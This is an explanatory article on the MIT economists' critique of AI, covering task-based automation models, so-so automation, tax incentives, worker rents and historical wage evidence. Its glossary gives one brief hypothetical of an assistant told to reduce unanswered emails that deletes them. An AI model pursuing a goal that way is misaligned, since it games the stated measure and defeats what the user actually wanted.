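# The Direction of Technology and Concentrated Power: MIT Economists' Critique of AI

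## The argument in outline and the economics behind it

Since 2018 a small group of economists, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has developed a critique of artificial intelligence (AI) that focuses more on who decides which machines to build than on how powerful the machines are. In their view, a narrow group of technology leaders is steering AI towards replacing and monitoring workers, although the same techniques could make workers more capable. The critique grew out of labour economics, particularly a theory of how machines take over some kinds of work while new kinds appear. It also draws on the study of political institutions, because the economists hold that most people have shared in the gains from technology only where they had the power to demand a share.

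### The economists and their work

Daron Acemoglu, an Institute Professor at MIT, is the central figure and has contributed to nearly all the main works. Simon Johnson, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, has written with Acemoglu since the early 2000s on how institutions affect prosperity, and draws on that research in the critique. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, studies how technology and international trade affect jobs, skills and pay. In 2003, he, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane showed why computers were so good at replacing people in routine tasks, those that a fixed set of rules can describe. Pascual Restrepo, who was at Boston University when the main models appeared, developed the mathematics with Acemoglu.

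Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson work together through MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, which Acemoglu leads with the other two as co-directors. MIT planned for the centre to succeed an earlier initiative on the future of work on 1 July 2025, with a gift from the foundation of James and Cathleen Stone. It formally opened on 3 November 2025, as MIT News reported in *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches*. Its researchers study how worsening jobs for people without a college degree add to inequality of income and wealth.

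Acemoglu and Restrepo began this line of work with two papers in 2018. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they gave a compact version of the model and used it to interpret American employment since the Second World War. Google and Microsoft helped fund that article, so some of the group's research money has come from the industry it criticises. Acemoglu moved the argument from wages to citizenship in *Harms of AI* (2021), where he wrote that the costs of AI are not inherent in the technology and come from its use "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens". He also granted that no conclusive evidence yet showed those costs to be imminent or substantial.

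*Power and Progress*, a history of technology by Acemoglu and Johnson, followed in 2023. It mainly criticises what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that machines that raise output will also raise wages and so benefit everyone. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay by the law professor Chesterman (2025), summarises their counterargument that people today live better than their ancestors partly because workers and citizens in early industrial societies organised and forced the owners of the machines to share the gains. In 2024 Acemoglu and Johnson won the Nobel prize in economics with the political scientist James Robinson. The prize honoured their earlier research on institutions and prosperity, not their views on AI.

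In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) turned the critique into a set of policy proposals in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. In August, Acemoglu published a book on a wider subject than AI, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?: Remaking a Politics of Shared Prosperity* (2026). According to Dizikes (2026), in *Retooling to help democracy revive*, Acemoglu traces the troubles of democracy to an economy that stopped delivering for people without degrees, and calls for a "working-class liberalism" built on jobs, public services and shared prosperity.

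### The economic vocabulary

The theory starts from the task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can do. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, making a shirt involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and taking the finished goods to the shop. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over one without taking over the others.

Automation moves a task from people to machines or software, as would happen if a robot laid the electrical cable on a building site. A new task is work that did not exist before and that needs human expertise. Fibre-optic networks, for instance, gave electricians systems to plan, install and maintain that nobody had previously needed to understand. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues regard these as closer to more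 of the same work than to new work, because people could learn the skills quickly and the pay was correspondingly low. In their account, high pay comes from scarce expertise. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent collisions, but crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000.

Productivity is output for a given amount of work. An electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper and wires five rooms in the time that four used to take has become 25 per cent more productive. The labour share is the part of national income, or of a firm's value added, that goes to workers. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that adds $100,000 of value in a year and pays its staff $60,000 has a labour share of 60 per cent. According to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite,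 the US labour share fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016 in manufacturing, and from 58 to 52 per cent in national income.

Acemoglu and Restrepo connect these quantities in a simple picture. They place all the tasks of an economy along a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines at the upper end. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the tasks above it. Automation pushes I upwards. New tasks push N upwards and, because the line always has a length of one, the oldest tasks drop off the lower end. In the special case where each task takes a fixed share of total value, the labour share is simply

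labour share = N − I.

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so that labour receives 60 per cent. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks, I rises to 0.5 and labour receives 50 per cent. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, labour receives 60 per cent again. In the model, automation always lowers the labour share of the industry where it happens, and new tasks always raise it.

The effect on pay is less certain, because total pay is value added multiplied by the labour share. If the bakery installs an oven that reduces its labour share from 60 to 50 per cent, its value added has to grow from $100,000 to $120,000 to keep total pay at $60,000. That might happen with a very good oven, but not with a mediocre one. In the model, automation can therefore make workers better off, and the economists say explicitly that such automation exists.

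Worker rents are pay above what a worker could earn in the next best job. A machinist who earns $35 an hour at a firm with a hit product, and who could get $28 elsewhere, receives a rent of $7 an hour. Rents matter to the critique because they give an employer a reason, largely unrelated to how good the machine is, to automate a job.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from AI companies and from safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A single such system could keep a firm's books, draft its contracts and design its next product as well as the employees who do those jobs now. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence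 means an AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. An assistant told to reduce the number of unanswered emails is misaligned in a small way if it deletes them. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A town that loses its only factory may be poor for a generation and then recover, but humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe. Chesterman describes two ways people fear this could happen. The machine's objectives might not match ours, or a superintelligence might regard people much as people regard ants.

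### The six premises

The four economists' argument can be reconstructed from their works as six premises, the last of which is also the conclusion, although none of them sets it out as a numbered list.

1. Technology has a direction that people choose. Direction here means which kinds of innovation receive effort and money, as distinct from how fast innovation goes overall; economists study it under the name of directed technical change. Acemoglu and Johnson read the past thousand years as a series of fights over it, with winners and losers each time.

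2. Markets can choose badly. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the firms which buy AI and the firms which build it both have reasons to prefer automation, even where tools that helped workers would produce more. Among those reasons they count managers' wish to weaken unions or to capture workers' rents, business models that already depend on selling automation software, and an ideology among computer scientists that treats AGI as the highest goal of the field.

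3. The present direction favours automation with modest gains, along with surveillance. This is a claim about the facts, and the three authors concede that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence for where the effort is going. The premise does not require AI to be weak. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Acemoglu praised AI's mathematical proofs and rejected the view that the models merely string together plausible words.

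4. That direction concentrates income and political power in a few hands. Automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, and the ownership of capital is far more unequal than pay. Surveillance adds to the power of managers and governments over the people they watch. Acemoglu and colleagues also hold that concentrated wealth makes democratic government worse and less stable.

5. Another direction is feasible, and policy can bring it about. The alternative is pro-worker technology, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The February 2026 paper considers nine policy directions, and *Power and Progress* puts more weight on countervailing power, meaning organised groups or institutions, such as unions, courts and voters, that can check those who hold economic or political power. Acemoglu has hopes of the engineers as well. He told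 the hosts of Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* podcast that most of the battle would be won if the talented people going into technology set out to build AI that complements human work.

6. So control by an elite, more than superintelligence, is the danger to attend to. The economist Joshua Gans reprinted a series of questions that Acemoglu had posted online; in one of them, as Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, records, Acemoglu asked whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", his name for AI that training on narrow metrics has made capable but unreliable. He thinks it is probably the latter. In another he wrote that if AI will shape the future of a democratic society, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide".

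### The step to the conclusion

Someone who accepts the first five premises has good reason to think that elite control of AI is a serious danger and that policy can reduce it. But those premises don't address how likely a superintelligent system is or how much harm it would do, so a reader could accept them all and still regard superintelligence as the greater threat. To rank the dangers as premise 6 does, the critics also need a claim about how likely and how severe the risk from superintelligence is. Whether someone ranks the risk of human extinction above a near-certain rise in inequality may depend on whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or one in a million.

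The critics do supply some of this. In February 2026 Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote that they were "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". But this addresses timing rather than severity, and timing also affects premise 5. They acknowledge that an organisation which expects AGI within a few years may see little point in building tools for workers, since AGI would aim to replace most of what those workers do. If their scepticism is wrong, their ranking of dangers and the hope of a pro-worker direction would both be weaker.

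Someone can reject premise 6 and still accept the others. A safety advocate who worries about extinction may also believe that a few companies are making bad choices on everyone's behalf.

### Differences of emphasis

The four economists do not rely equally on all six premises. Restrepo's work with Acemoglu mostly concerns the economic ones, especially whether automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks. Autor approaches the subject through expertise, asking what makes it valuable, who can acquire it, and how AI might extend it. He also seems the most willing to leave the outcome open. The subtitle of *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor 2022) describes economists' thinking as moving from "unbridled enthusiasm" through "qualified optimism" to "vast uncertainty".

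Johnson contributes most on elites and the visions they impose. In a summary for the paperback of *Power and Progress*, which Chesterman quotes, Johnson and Acemoglu warned of very bad results where "deluded technology leaders" can force their "messianic visions" on everyone else. Their paper with Autor is noticeably milder. In it, the three write that automation is neither immoral nor intrinsically undesirable, and they say little about the ideology of computer science because, they say, they are "economists and not philosophers".

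Acemoglu goes furthest in tying the economics to the survival of democracy. He told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that he did not think a liberal democracy could exist if 50, 60 or 70 per cent of people became jobless and felt dispensable. The contrast between superintelligence and distorted intelligence is also his own.

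## How the direction of technology is chosen

Acemoglu was writing about the direction of technology long before he worried about AI, partly because of a puzzle about pay. The number of American college graduates grew rapidly in the 1970s, which should have made them cheaper to hire. But by the 1980s, the gap between their pay and other workers' was widening. One possible explanation is that having so many graduates made it profitable to invent tools for them. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) gave a general theory of how this could happen, and the first premise of the later critique of AI depends on that theory.

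### What inventors compare

Take two factors of production, the economists' name for the things firms combine to make goods, such as land, machinery and different kinds of labour. Let L be workers without degrees and Z be graduates. Each group works with its own kind of tools, so an inventor has to decide whose tools to improve, and goes where the profit is higher. The comparison is

profit from improving Z ÷ profit from improving L = (pZ ÷ pL)^(1/β) × (Z ÷ L).

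Here pZ and pL are the prices of the goods that each group makes, Z and L are the sizes of the two groups, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The ratio of prices is the price effect. Goods made by a scarce group are expensive, so helping that group make more of them is profitable. The ratio of group sizes is the market-size effect. A tool for graduates sells more copies if there are more graduates.

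These effects pull in opposite directions, and the winner depends on how easily firms can swap one group for the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two factors when the ratio of their prices changes by one per cent. Once prices have settled and both kinds of invention are equally profitable,

AZ ÷ AL = constant × (Z ÷ L)^(σ − 1),

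where AZ and AL measure how advanced each group's tools are. In words, when firms can swap the groups easily (σ above 1), inventors favour the abundant one, and when they can't (σ below 1), inventors favour the scarce one. Suppose the number of graduates doubles relative to other workers. If σ is 1.5, graduates' tools end up about 41 per cent more advanced, relative to the other group's, than they were before. If σ is 0.5, they end up about 29 per cent less advanced.

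Relative pay follows the same kind of rule, with σ − 2 as the exponent. If σ is 2.5, doubling the number of graduates lowers their relative pay by 24 per cent while the tools stay the same, but raises it to 41 per cent above its starting level once inventors have responded.

Abundant workers can gain even from tools made for other workers. Suppose a restaurant needs both cooks and porters, and cooks are scarce. A better stove lets each cook make more meals, so the restaurant needs more porters. In the theory, when the supply of a factor grows, inventors respond in a way that always raises its relative pay above what it would have been with unchanged tools. Its relative pay rises above its level before the supply grew only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the factors, is above 2.

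Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) provides an unusually clean test of how the supply of inputs affects the direction of technology. The American Civil War cut British mills off from American cotton, so they turned to lower-quality Indian cotton. Inventors then developed machines suited to Indian cotton. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton returned to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was now much more plentiful relative to American cotton.

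This is good evidence for the first premise, but only if "choose" is meant in a weak sense. In the theory, thousands of inventors each pursue a profit, and their combined decisions set the direction without anyone choosing it for society. A government can change the direction by changing the profits.

In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a review of *Power and Progress*, Gans quotes Acemoglu and Johnson's statement that "technology does not have a preordained direction, and nothing about it is inevitable". On his reading, they accept that prices and regulations influence technology's direction but think powerful people have a lot of discretion over the big questions, such as whether to save labour or make it more productive. Firms often say they must automate or lose to competitors. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that firms in countries where workers have more power have made different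 choices and still sell to the world. Gans finds this reply compelling.

German workers elect members of company boards, and German factories use more robots per worker than American ones. If German workers have done better than American workers, the reason may have more to do with what employers did for the people whose tasks they automated than with how much they automated.

### Britain before and after 1840

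The stronger claim depends on history, and *Power and Progress* bases much of its case on three periods. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides from May 2026, Acemoglu divides British industrialisation into two phases. From about 1750, the emphasis was on automation, real wages stagnated or fell, and workers lost much of their control over how they worked. Things improved from the 1830s, which Acemoglu attributes to political reform, organised labour and a redirection of technology. The book gives railways as one example of this redirection, since they created many new kinds of work.

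The figures most often cited for this turn come from *Engels' Pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Historians have argued about the early wage figures for decades. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Using a new series, Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that the living standards of working-class families rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Much of the disagreement is about what workers paid for food, rent and clothing. If Lindert and Williamson were closer to the truth, workers began to share in the gains before most of the reforms that Acemoglu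 and Johnson credit.

The cause of the turn is also in dispute. Allen explains it without a change in politics. In his account, new machines made capital scarce and profits high, the owners saved and invested those profits, and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated for everyone to work with.

The dates also partly conflict with the political account. Some reforms fit it: Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, limited children's factory hours in 1833 and repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846. But the Reform Act of 1832 left most workers without a vote, and large numbers of urban working men gained one only in 1867, well after wages had started to rise. It is hard to see how the working-class vote could have started that rise, though political pressure may still have helped, for instance through strikes and fear of unrest.

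### The United States from 1945 to the 1970s

As Gans summarises the book, electrified American factories needed engineers and managers to keep redesigning production, and workers to weld, punch metal and run specialised machines. Their greater output then created jobs for clerks and sales staff in wholesale and retail trade. But Gans notes that the first four decades of the twentieth century were not good for workers, and that the benefits spread widely only after the Second World War, when unions were strong.

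By then pay was keeping up with output. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel (2015), of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with union links, calculated that between 1948 and 1973 American productivity rose by about 97 per cent and a typical worker's hourly pay rose by about 91 per cent.

New kinds of work also appeared that people without degrees could do. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Autor and others, which found that between 1940 and 1980 a large share of new work was in the middle of the pay scale, in skilled factory jobs such as numerically controlled machining and skilled office jobs such as stenography. This is probably the best evidence that the technology itself differed in those years, because it is about the kinds of work that appeared and not only what people earned.

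Other explanations fit the wage figures about as well. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), attribute much of the pattern to schooling, because the supply of educated workers grew faster than employers' demand for them and held down the wage premium for a degree. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), attributes it to the delayed benefits of a few great inventions, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, that could happen only once. Strong unions, mass schooling and electric machinery all spread through the same country within a few decades of one another, so it may never be possible to separate their effects.

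### The United States since 1980

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) report that American output per person doubled between 1980 and 2017, while the median real wage grew by 16 per cent. Over the same period, real earnings for men with only a high-school diploma fell by 6 per cent, and the labour share in non-farm private business fell from 63 to 56 per cent. They also report that the number of industrial robots per thousand manufacturing workers rose from 2.5 in 1993 to 20 in 2019.

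Most of the new work after 1980 was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation mainly displaced people in factories and offices. A displaced machinist could rarely take one of the new jobs without going back to college. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson connect this change to the decline of union power in the 1970s and 1980s, which left managers freer to cut labour costs.

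Autor himself has helped develop two other explanations. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), he, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), he and several other economists traced much of the decline in the labour share to the growth of very large, profitable firms that pay out little of their income as wages. Technology may have helped those firms grow, but this is a different explanation from robots taking over tasks.

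Some of the decline may also be due to how it is measured. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that about a third of the published fall in the US labour share came from how statisticians estimate self-employed people's earnings. Comparing output per person with the median wage also makes the gap look larger than it is, because the wage figure leaves out benefits such as health insurance and is usually adjusted for inflation with a different price index.

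All three cases fit the view that growth can leave workers behind for decades and that institutions affect whether it does. They are weaker evidence that powerful people changed the technology rather than the division of the proceeds. National wage data can look much the same whether a union wins a pay rise or persuades a firm to buy a different machine.

### Where profit and public benefit part

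The second premise is that private choices can lead to the wrong technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own theory gives one reason to doubt this, because in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) they showed that automation can limit itself. As machines take over tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to what it can produce, so replacing people saves less and inventors earn more by creating new tasks for workers. The economy returns to a balance between automation and the creation of new tasks, unless machines are so cheap that they end up doing everything.

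Acemoglu now stresses the opposite, writing in the 2026 slides that no automatic market correction directs progress towards shared prosperity. Both claims can be true if the economy returns to a bad balance, which requires a lasting gap between what is profitable and what is good for society.

Such a gap is easiest to measure in the tax system, which taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that American taxes take between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of what a firm spends on labour. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

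About half of that fall came from depreciation allowances, the rules on how quickly a firm can deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $100,000. If it has to spread the cost evenly over ten years, starting in the middle of the first, it can deduct $5,000 in that year, which saves $1,050 at the current corporate rate of 21 per cent. If it can deduct the full cost at once, it saves $21,000 in the first year. If the firm borrows the money, it can also deduct the interest, and the effective tax on the machine can fall below zero. A firm can deduct wages immediately too, but they are still subject to income and payroll taxes.

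The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately only until the end of 2022, after which the share fell by 20 percentage points a year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, permanently restored full immediate deduction for most equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. It also lets firms once again deduct domestic research costs, including software development, in the year they spend the money. The act gave workers temporary deductions for tips and overtime but left the payroll tax unchanged. The gap is therefore probably about as wide as it was just after the 2017 reform, and firms can now expect it to last.

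Suppose a firm pays $100 to have a person do a task. Of that, $30 is tax, and the person would not do the task for less than the remaining $70. If a machine can do it for $98, the firm buys the machine and saves $2. If the person then stops working, society has spent $98 on machinery to avoid work that cost $70, excluding tax. A machine that did the task for $40 would be worth buying even without the tax, so the harm comes from machines that save firms very little.

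The three economists estimate that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Moving to these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent, raise employment by 4 per cent and raise the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The employment gain is large, but the labour share would recover only a small part of the seven points it lost after 1980, which suggests that tax explains only a little of the decline.

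The ranking of the two tax rates also depends on the supplies of labour and capital responding about equally to taxes, and on the labour market working less well than the capital market, as Lawrence Katz pointed out when the paper appeared. If investors moved their money elsewhere when taxes rose, the best rate on capital would be lower.

Two Washington think tanks objected to the argument more directly. ITIF (2020), which works on technology policy, disputed the comparison of tax rates in a related MIT report and argued that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, complained that the economists forget the useful things cashiers can do once self-checkout machines have freed them. This second objection is mostly mistaken, because workers in the model do move to other tasks, and employment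 falls only because lower pay leads some to work less. But the model treats all workers as interchangeable, so it can't show how long a particular cashier might spend looking for a job.

A study of American counties that the three economists cite is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of their argument. In counties where firms were more exposed to the generous depreciation rules, investment was 3.3 per cent higher and employment 2 per cent higher, with no change in wages, so cheaper equipment apparently created jobs. The economists would answer that most equipment helps people or does what machines already did, and that only equipment that takes over further tasks displaces workers. They calculate that lower taxes on labour would still have created far more jobs than the cuts to capital taxes between 2000 and 2018.

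*Worker rents.* The machinist from the previous section earned $35 an hour and could get $28 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $32 an hour saves the employer $3. But society uses $32 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth $28 in the next best job, so it loses $4 an hour. The machinist loses $7. Economists call this rent dissipation, and it would happen even if taxes were neutral. Acemoglu and colleagues argue more generally that firms may choose machines that lower overall productivity, as long as the share of output going to managers and shareholders grows by more than output shrinks.

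Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, using American data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over, and compared pay within each group. Losses should be fairly even across a group if firms automated without regard to rents, but largest among its higher earners if firms targeted rents. The largest losses were near the top of each group, roughly between the 70th and 95th percentiles.

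They concluded that automation accounted for 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups, and that about a fifth of this came from lost rents. They also estimated that this inefficient automation cancelled between 60 and 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. If that is right, the main effect of the machines American firms installed over those 36 years was to move money from workers to owners. But the estimate depends on treating high pay within a group as a rent. Some of those workers may have been better at their jobs in ways that census data don't record, and replacing them with cheaper machines would then be efficient.

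Path dependence can also keep a technology ahead after the reasons for its early lead have gone. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, uses nuclear power as an example. Heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the US Navy chose light water for its submarines, private companies built on that experience, and light-water reactors became standard almost everywhere except Canada. By the time the public began to worry about safety, the alternatives were far behind.

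Scientists in Gans's model make a related mistake, which Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani had identified earlier. A scientist who joins a popular line of research considers their own chance of sharing the reward, but not that they slightly reduce everyone else's chance or that the neglected line needed them more. Too many people therefore work on the leading technology, even if it does no harm. This result supports the second premise, although Gans is one of the critics' more persistent opponents.

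Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue from path dependence that if decades of favourable taxes have already pushed research too far towards automation, setting taxes correctly today would not undo this, because inventors build on what exists and capture only part of the value they create. A government would also have to support the creation of new tasks and discourage automation research for a while. Economists have similarly argued that a carbon tax alone won't bring clean energy up to the level of fossil fuels. The three economists left the size of the effect to later work, so for now it is a well-argued possibility.

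The February 2026 paper explains what shapes the direction of AI. Start-ups often hope to be bought by the leading firms, which already sell automation software, so they build what fits those firms' business. A tool for workers that takes years to develop also has to compete with automation software that is ready now.

*Markups and side effects.* In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu combined several of these distortions in one model. Inventors respond to profit, which depends partly on the markup, the gap between a product's price and what it costs to make. Suppose two inventions would each bring society $10 million in benefits, but the maker of one can keep $6 million and the maker of the other only $2 million. More inventors will work on the first, even if it also harms people who never bought it. Using estimates from several earlier studies, Acemoglu found that the resulting errors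 in direction could be substantial. He described the evidence as suggestive and the figures for markups and side effects as rough, and small changes in either could alter the result.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

Someone who accepts these arguments must still decide which technologies deserve more support, often before they exist. The critics' record and examples show that this is difficult. *Power and Progress* describes how AI experts once wanted to stop training radiologists, but demand for radiologists rose. The experts had considered how well software could read scans but overlooked how much else the job involved.

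Acemoglu and colleagues give an even more awkward example when they compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, with Amazon Flex, an app that hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They regard the assistant as potentially good for workers and the app as bad, but guess that the two differ little technologically. They admit that they cannot forecast which approach will become dominant, or whether employers will find the assistant more profitable as a means of control.

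Chesterman recalls a dilemma about controlling technology that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Waiting until the harms are clear makes control difficult and expensive.

In his review of the book, Gans did not deny that people choose the direction of technology, but he doubted that Acemoglu and Johnson could tell where the present choices were leading. He saw no evidence for their assumption that employers would be shortsighted and discard expertise they later needed. Changing a firm to make use of AI is hard, so he expected firms to do it only where the gains were large. In his 2024 paper, he asked what a regulator should do if nobody knows beforehand which technology is harmful.

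The model has two competing technologies, A and B, and two periods. Each technology may turn out to be harmful, and people find out mainly by using it. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses A for a period and nothing bad happens, the chance that A is harmful falls to 25 per cent. If the whole economy does, it falls to zero. The chance for B, which nobody has tried, remains at 40 per cent. A regulator who blocks A in favour of B is therefore replacing a technology that society has begun to understand with an untried one.

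Gans finds that it can make sense to do more research on a technology already known to be harmful. Suppose technology A brings benefits of 10 and harm of 15, so nobody should use it. One more advance would raise the benefits to 20 and leave the harm at 15, making it worth using. If technology B has not advanced yet and has a 40 per cent chance of being just as harmful, a government trying to do the best for society would put more than half its scientists on A. The usual advice to spread research across several paths can therefore be wrong.

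He also ranks the tools a regulator might use. Making firms pay for harm after it happens works best, because a firm that may have to pay later will take account of a danger that it suspects but nobody has proved. A tax on known harm works at least as well as banning use, and banning research works worst. Outright bans may be right if the harm exceeds anything the technology could ever be worth. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, reach a similar practical view, warning that regulation of a fast-changing technology is very hard to get right and that too much of it discourages experiments.

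Gans's argument is strong against bans and against officials who think they can identify the best invention. It is weaker against the critics' complaint about work, because a liability rule would not address most of the harm they describe. Liability works for harms that a court can trace and value, such as a wrong dose from a medical system. A worker whose pay falls because employers across the country have bought the same software usually has nobody to sue. Often the employer has done nothing wrong, and some of the loss to workers is a gain to customers or shareholders.

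In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman respond differently to the same uncertainty. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, so it should adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows in proportion to the gains in productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. They disagree with Gans partly about how society learns. In their model it can learn while holding back, whereas in Gans's main model it learns only from use. Gans seems closer to the truth about effects on jobs, since no laboratory experiment can show what happens to wages when millions of people start using a tool. But a trial in one region or industry might show a good deal, and would be much easier to reverse than widespread adoption.

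A government could tax labour and machines more evenly without knowing which inventions would help workers, because firms would still choose the technology. For public spending, the critics would concentrate on sectors such as health care and education, where governments already pay many of the bills, and use competitive prizes so that officials do not have to pick a winner at the start.

An employer can still turn a tool like the cleaners' assistant from advice to surveillance without inventing anything new. Paying developers to build more of these tools would not determine how employers use them, and workers' bargaining power may matter more to that use than the direction of research.

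## So-so automation

Suppose again that a firm pays $98 for a machine to do work that had cost it $100. The firm makes a little money, and a worker loses a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo called machines like this "so-so" technologies in *Automation and New Tasks*, and much of the third premise, that automation has brought only modest gains, rests on the idea. The two economists think workers have more to fear from machines that are barely better than they are than from the highly capable ones that worry most critics of automation.

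### What the term covers

So-so automation displaces workers but barely raises productivity, because the machines are good enough for firms to buy but cost nearly as much as the workers they replace. This is most likely where wages are low. Whether a machine counts as so-so therefore depends on the wages of the workers it replaces. A floor-cleaning robot that costs $14 an hour to run saves 7 per cent where cleaners earn $15 an hour, and 50 per cent where they earn $28.

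So-so automation lasts because it is profitable, and taxes or worker rents can make it profitable even where society would do better without it. By contrast, firms get rid of a failed technology, such as a machine that costs more than the workers it replaced or keeps breaking down, and hire people again.

So-so automation need not be harmful in the ordinary sense. A so-so machine for spraying paint might be well worth having because nobody has to breathe the fumes. Highly productive technology can also be harmful, as when a pesticide doubles the harvest but poisons a river. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) points out that automation has often made work less dangerous and less physically taxing. A comparison of costs and wages leaves out these benefits.

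Highly productive automation cuts costs by a lot and creates more demand for other people's work than so-so automation does, but it can still hurt the people it replaces. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), found that this eliminated most operators' jobs but did not lower employment among later generations of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew. However, women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working ten years later.

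### Three effects on the demand for labour

Total pay, or the wage bill, follows the rule from the example of the bakery's oven:

wage bill = labour share × output,

with output measured as value added. A new technology can change either term.

The displacement effect is the fall in the labour share when machines take over tasks. But automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and therefore demand for workers in tasks that machines cannot do. Economists call this the productivity effect. Some of the added demand appears in the same industry, and some in other industries where customers spend the money they saved.

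The reinstatement effect is the rise in the labour share and output that new tasks cause. It has been large in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

So-so automation causes as much displacement as any other machine that takes over the same tasks, with very little productivity effect to offset it. How much would be enough? In the simplest version of the model, where each task takes a fixed share of total value and the amounts of labour and capital don't change, automating one more small task lowers the wage bill if

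ln(cost with workers ÷ cost with the machine) < 1 ÷ labour share.

The left side, a natural logarithm, is the productivity effect, and the right side is the displacement effect. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the right side is 1.67, so the wage bill falls unless the machine does the task for less than about a fifth of what workers cost. Most firms would gladly buy a machine that halved the cost of a task, yet by this formula it would still reduce the wage bill. The name "so-so" is slightly misleading, because many machines that reduce the demand for labour are good investments.

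### A worked example

A hypothetical factory spends $60 on wages and $40 on buildings and existing equipment to make each unit of a good. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost, $100. A new machine takes over tasks that cost $6 in wages per unit, so each unit now needs only $54 of labour.

Sales depend on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose it is 2. If wage rates stay the same,

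new wage bill = 54 × (100 ÷ new price)².

A so-so machine does the tasks for $5.70. The cost of the good falls by $0.30 to $99.70, sales rise by about 0.6 per cent, and the wage bill is $54 × 1.006, or about $54.30.

A very good machine does the same tasks for $0.60, which cuts the cost by $5.40 to $94.60. Sales rise by about 11.7 per cent, a little more than twice the 5.4 per cent price cut, because each further 1 per cent cut adds about 2 per cent to sales that have already grown. The wage bill is $54 × 1.117, or about $60.30.

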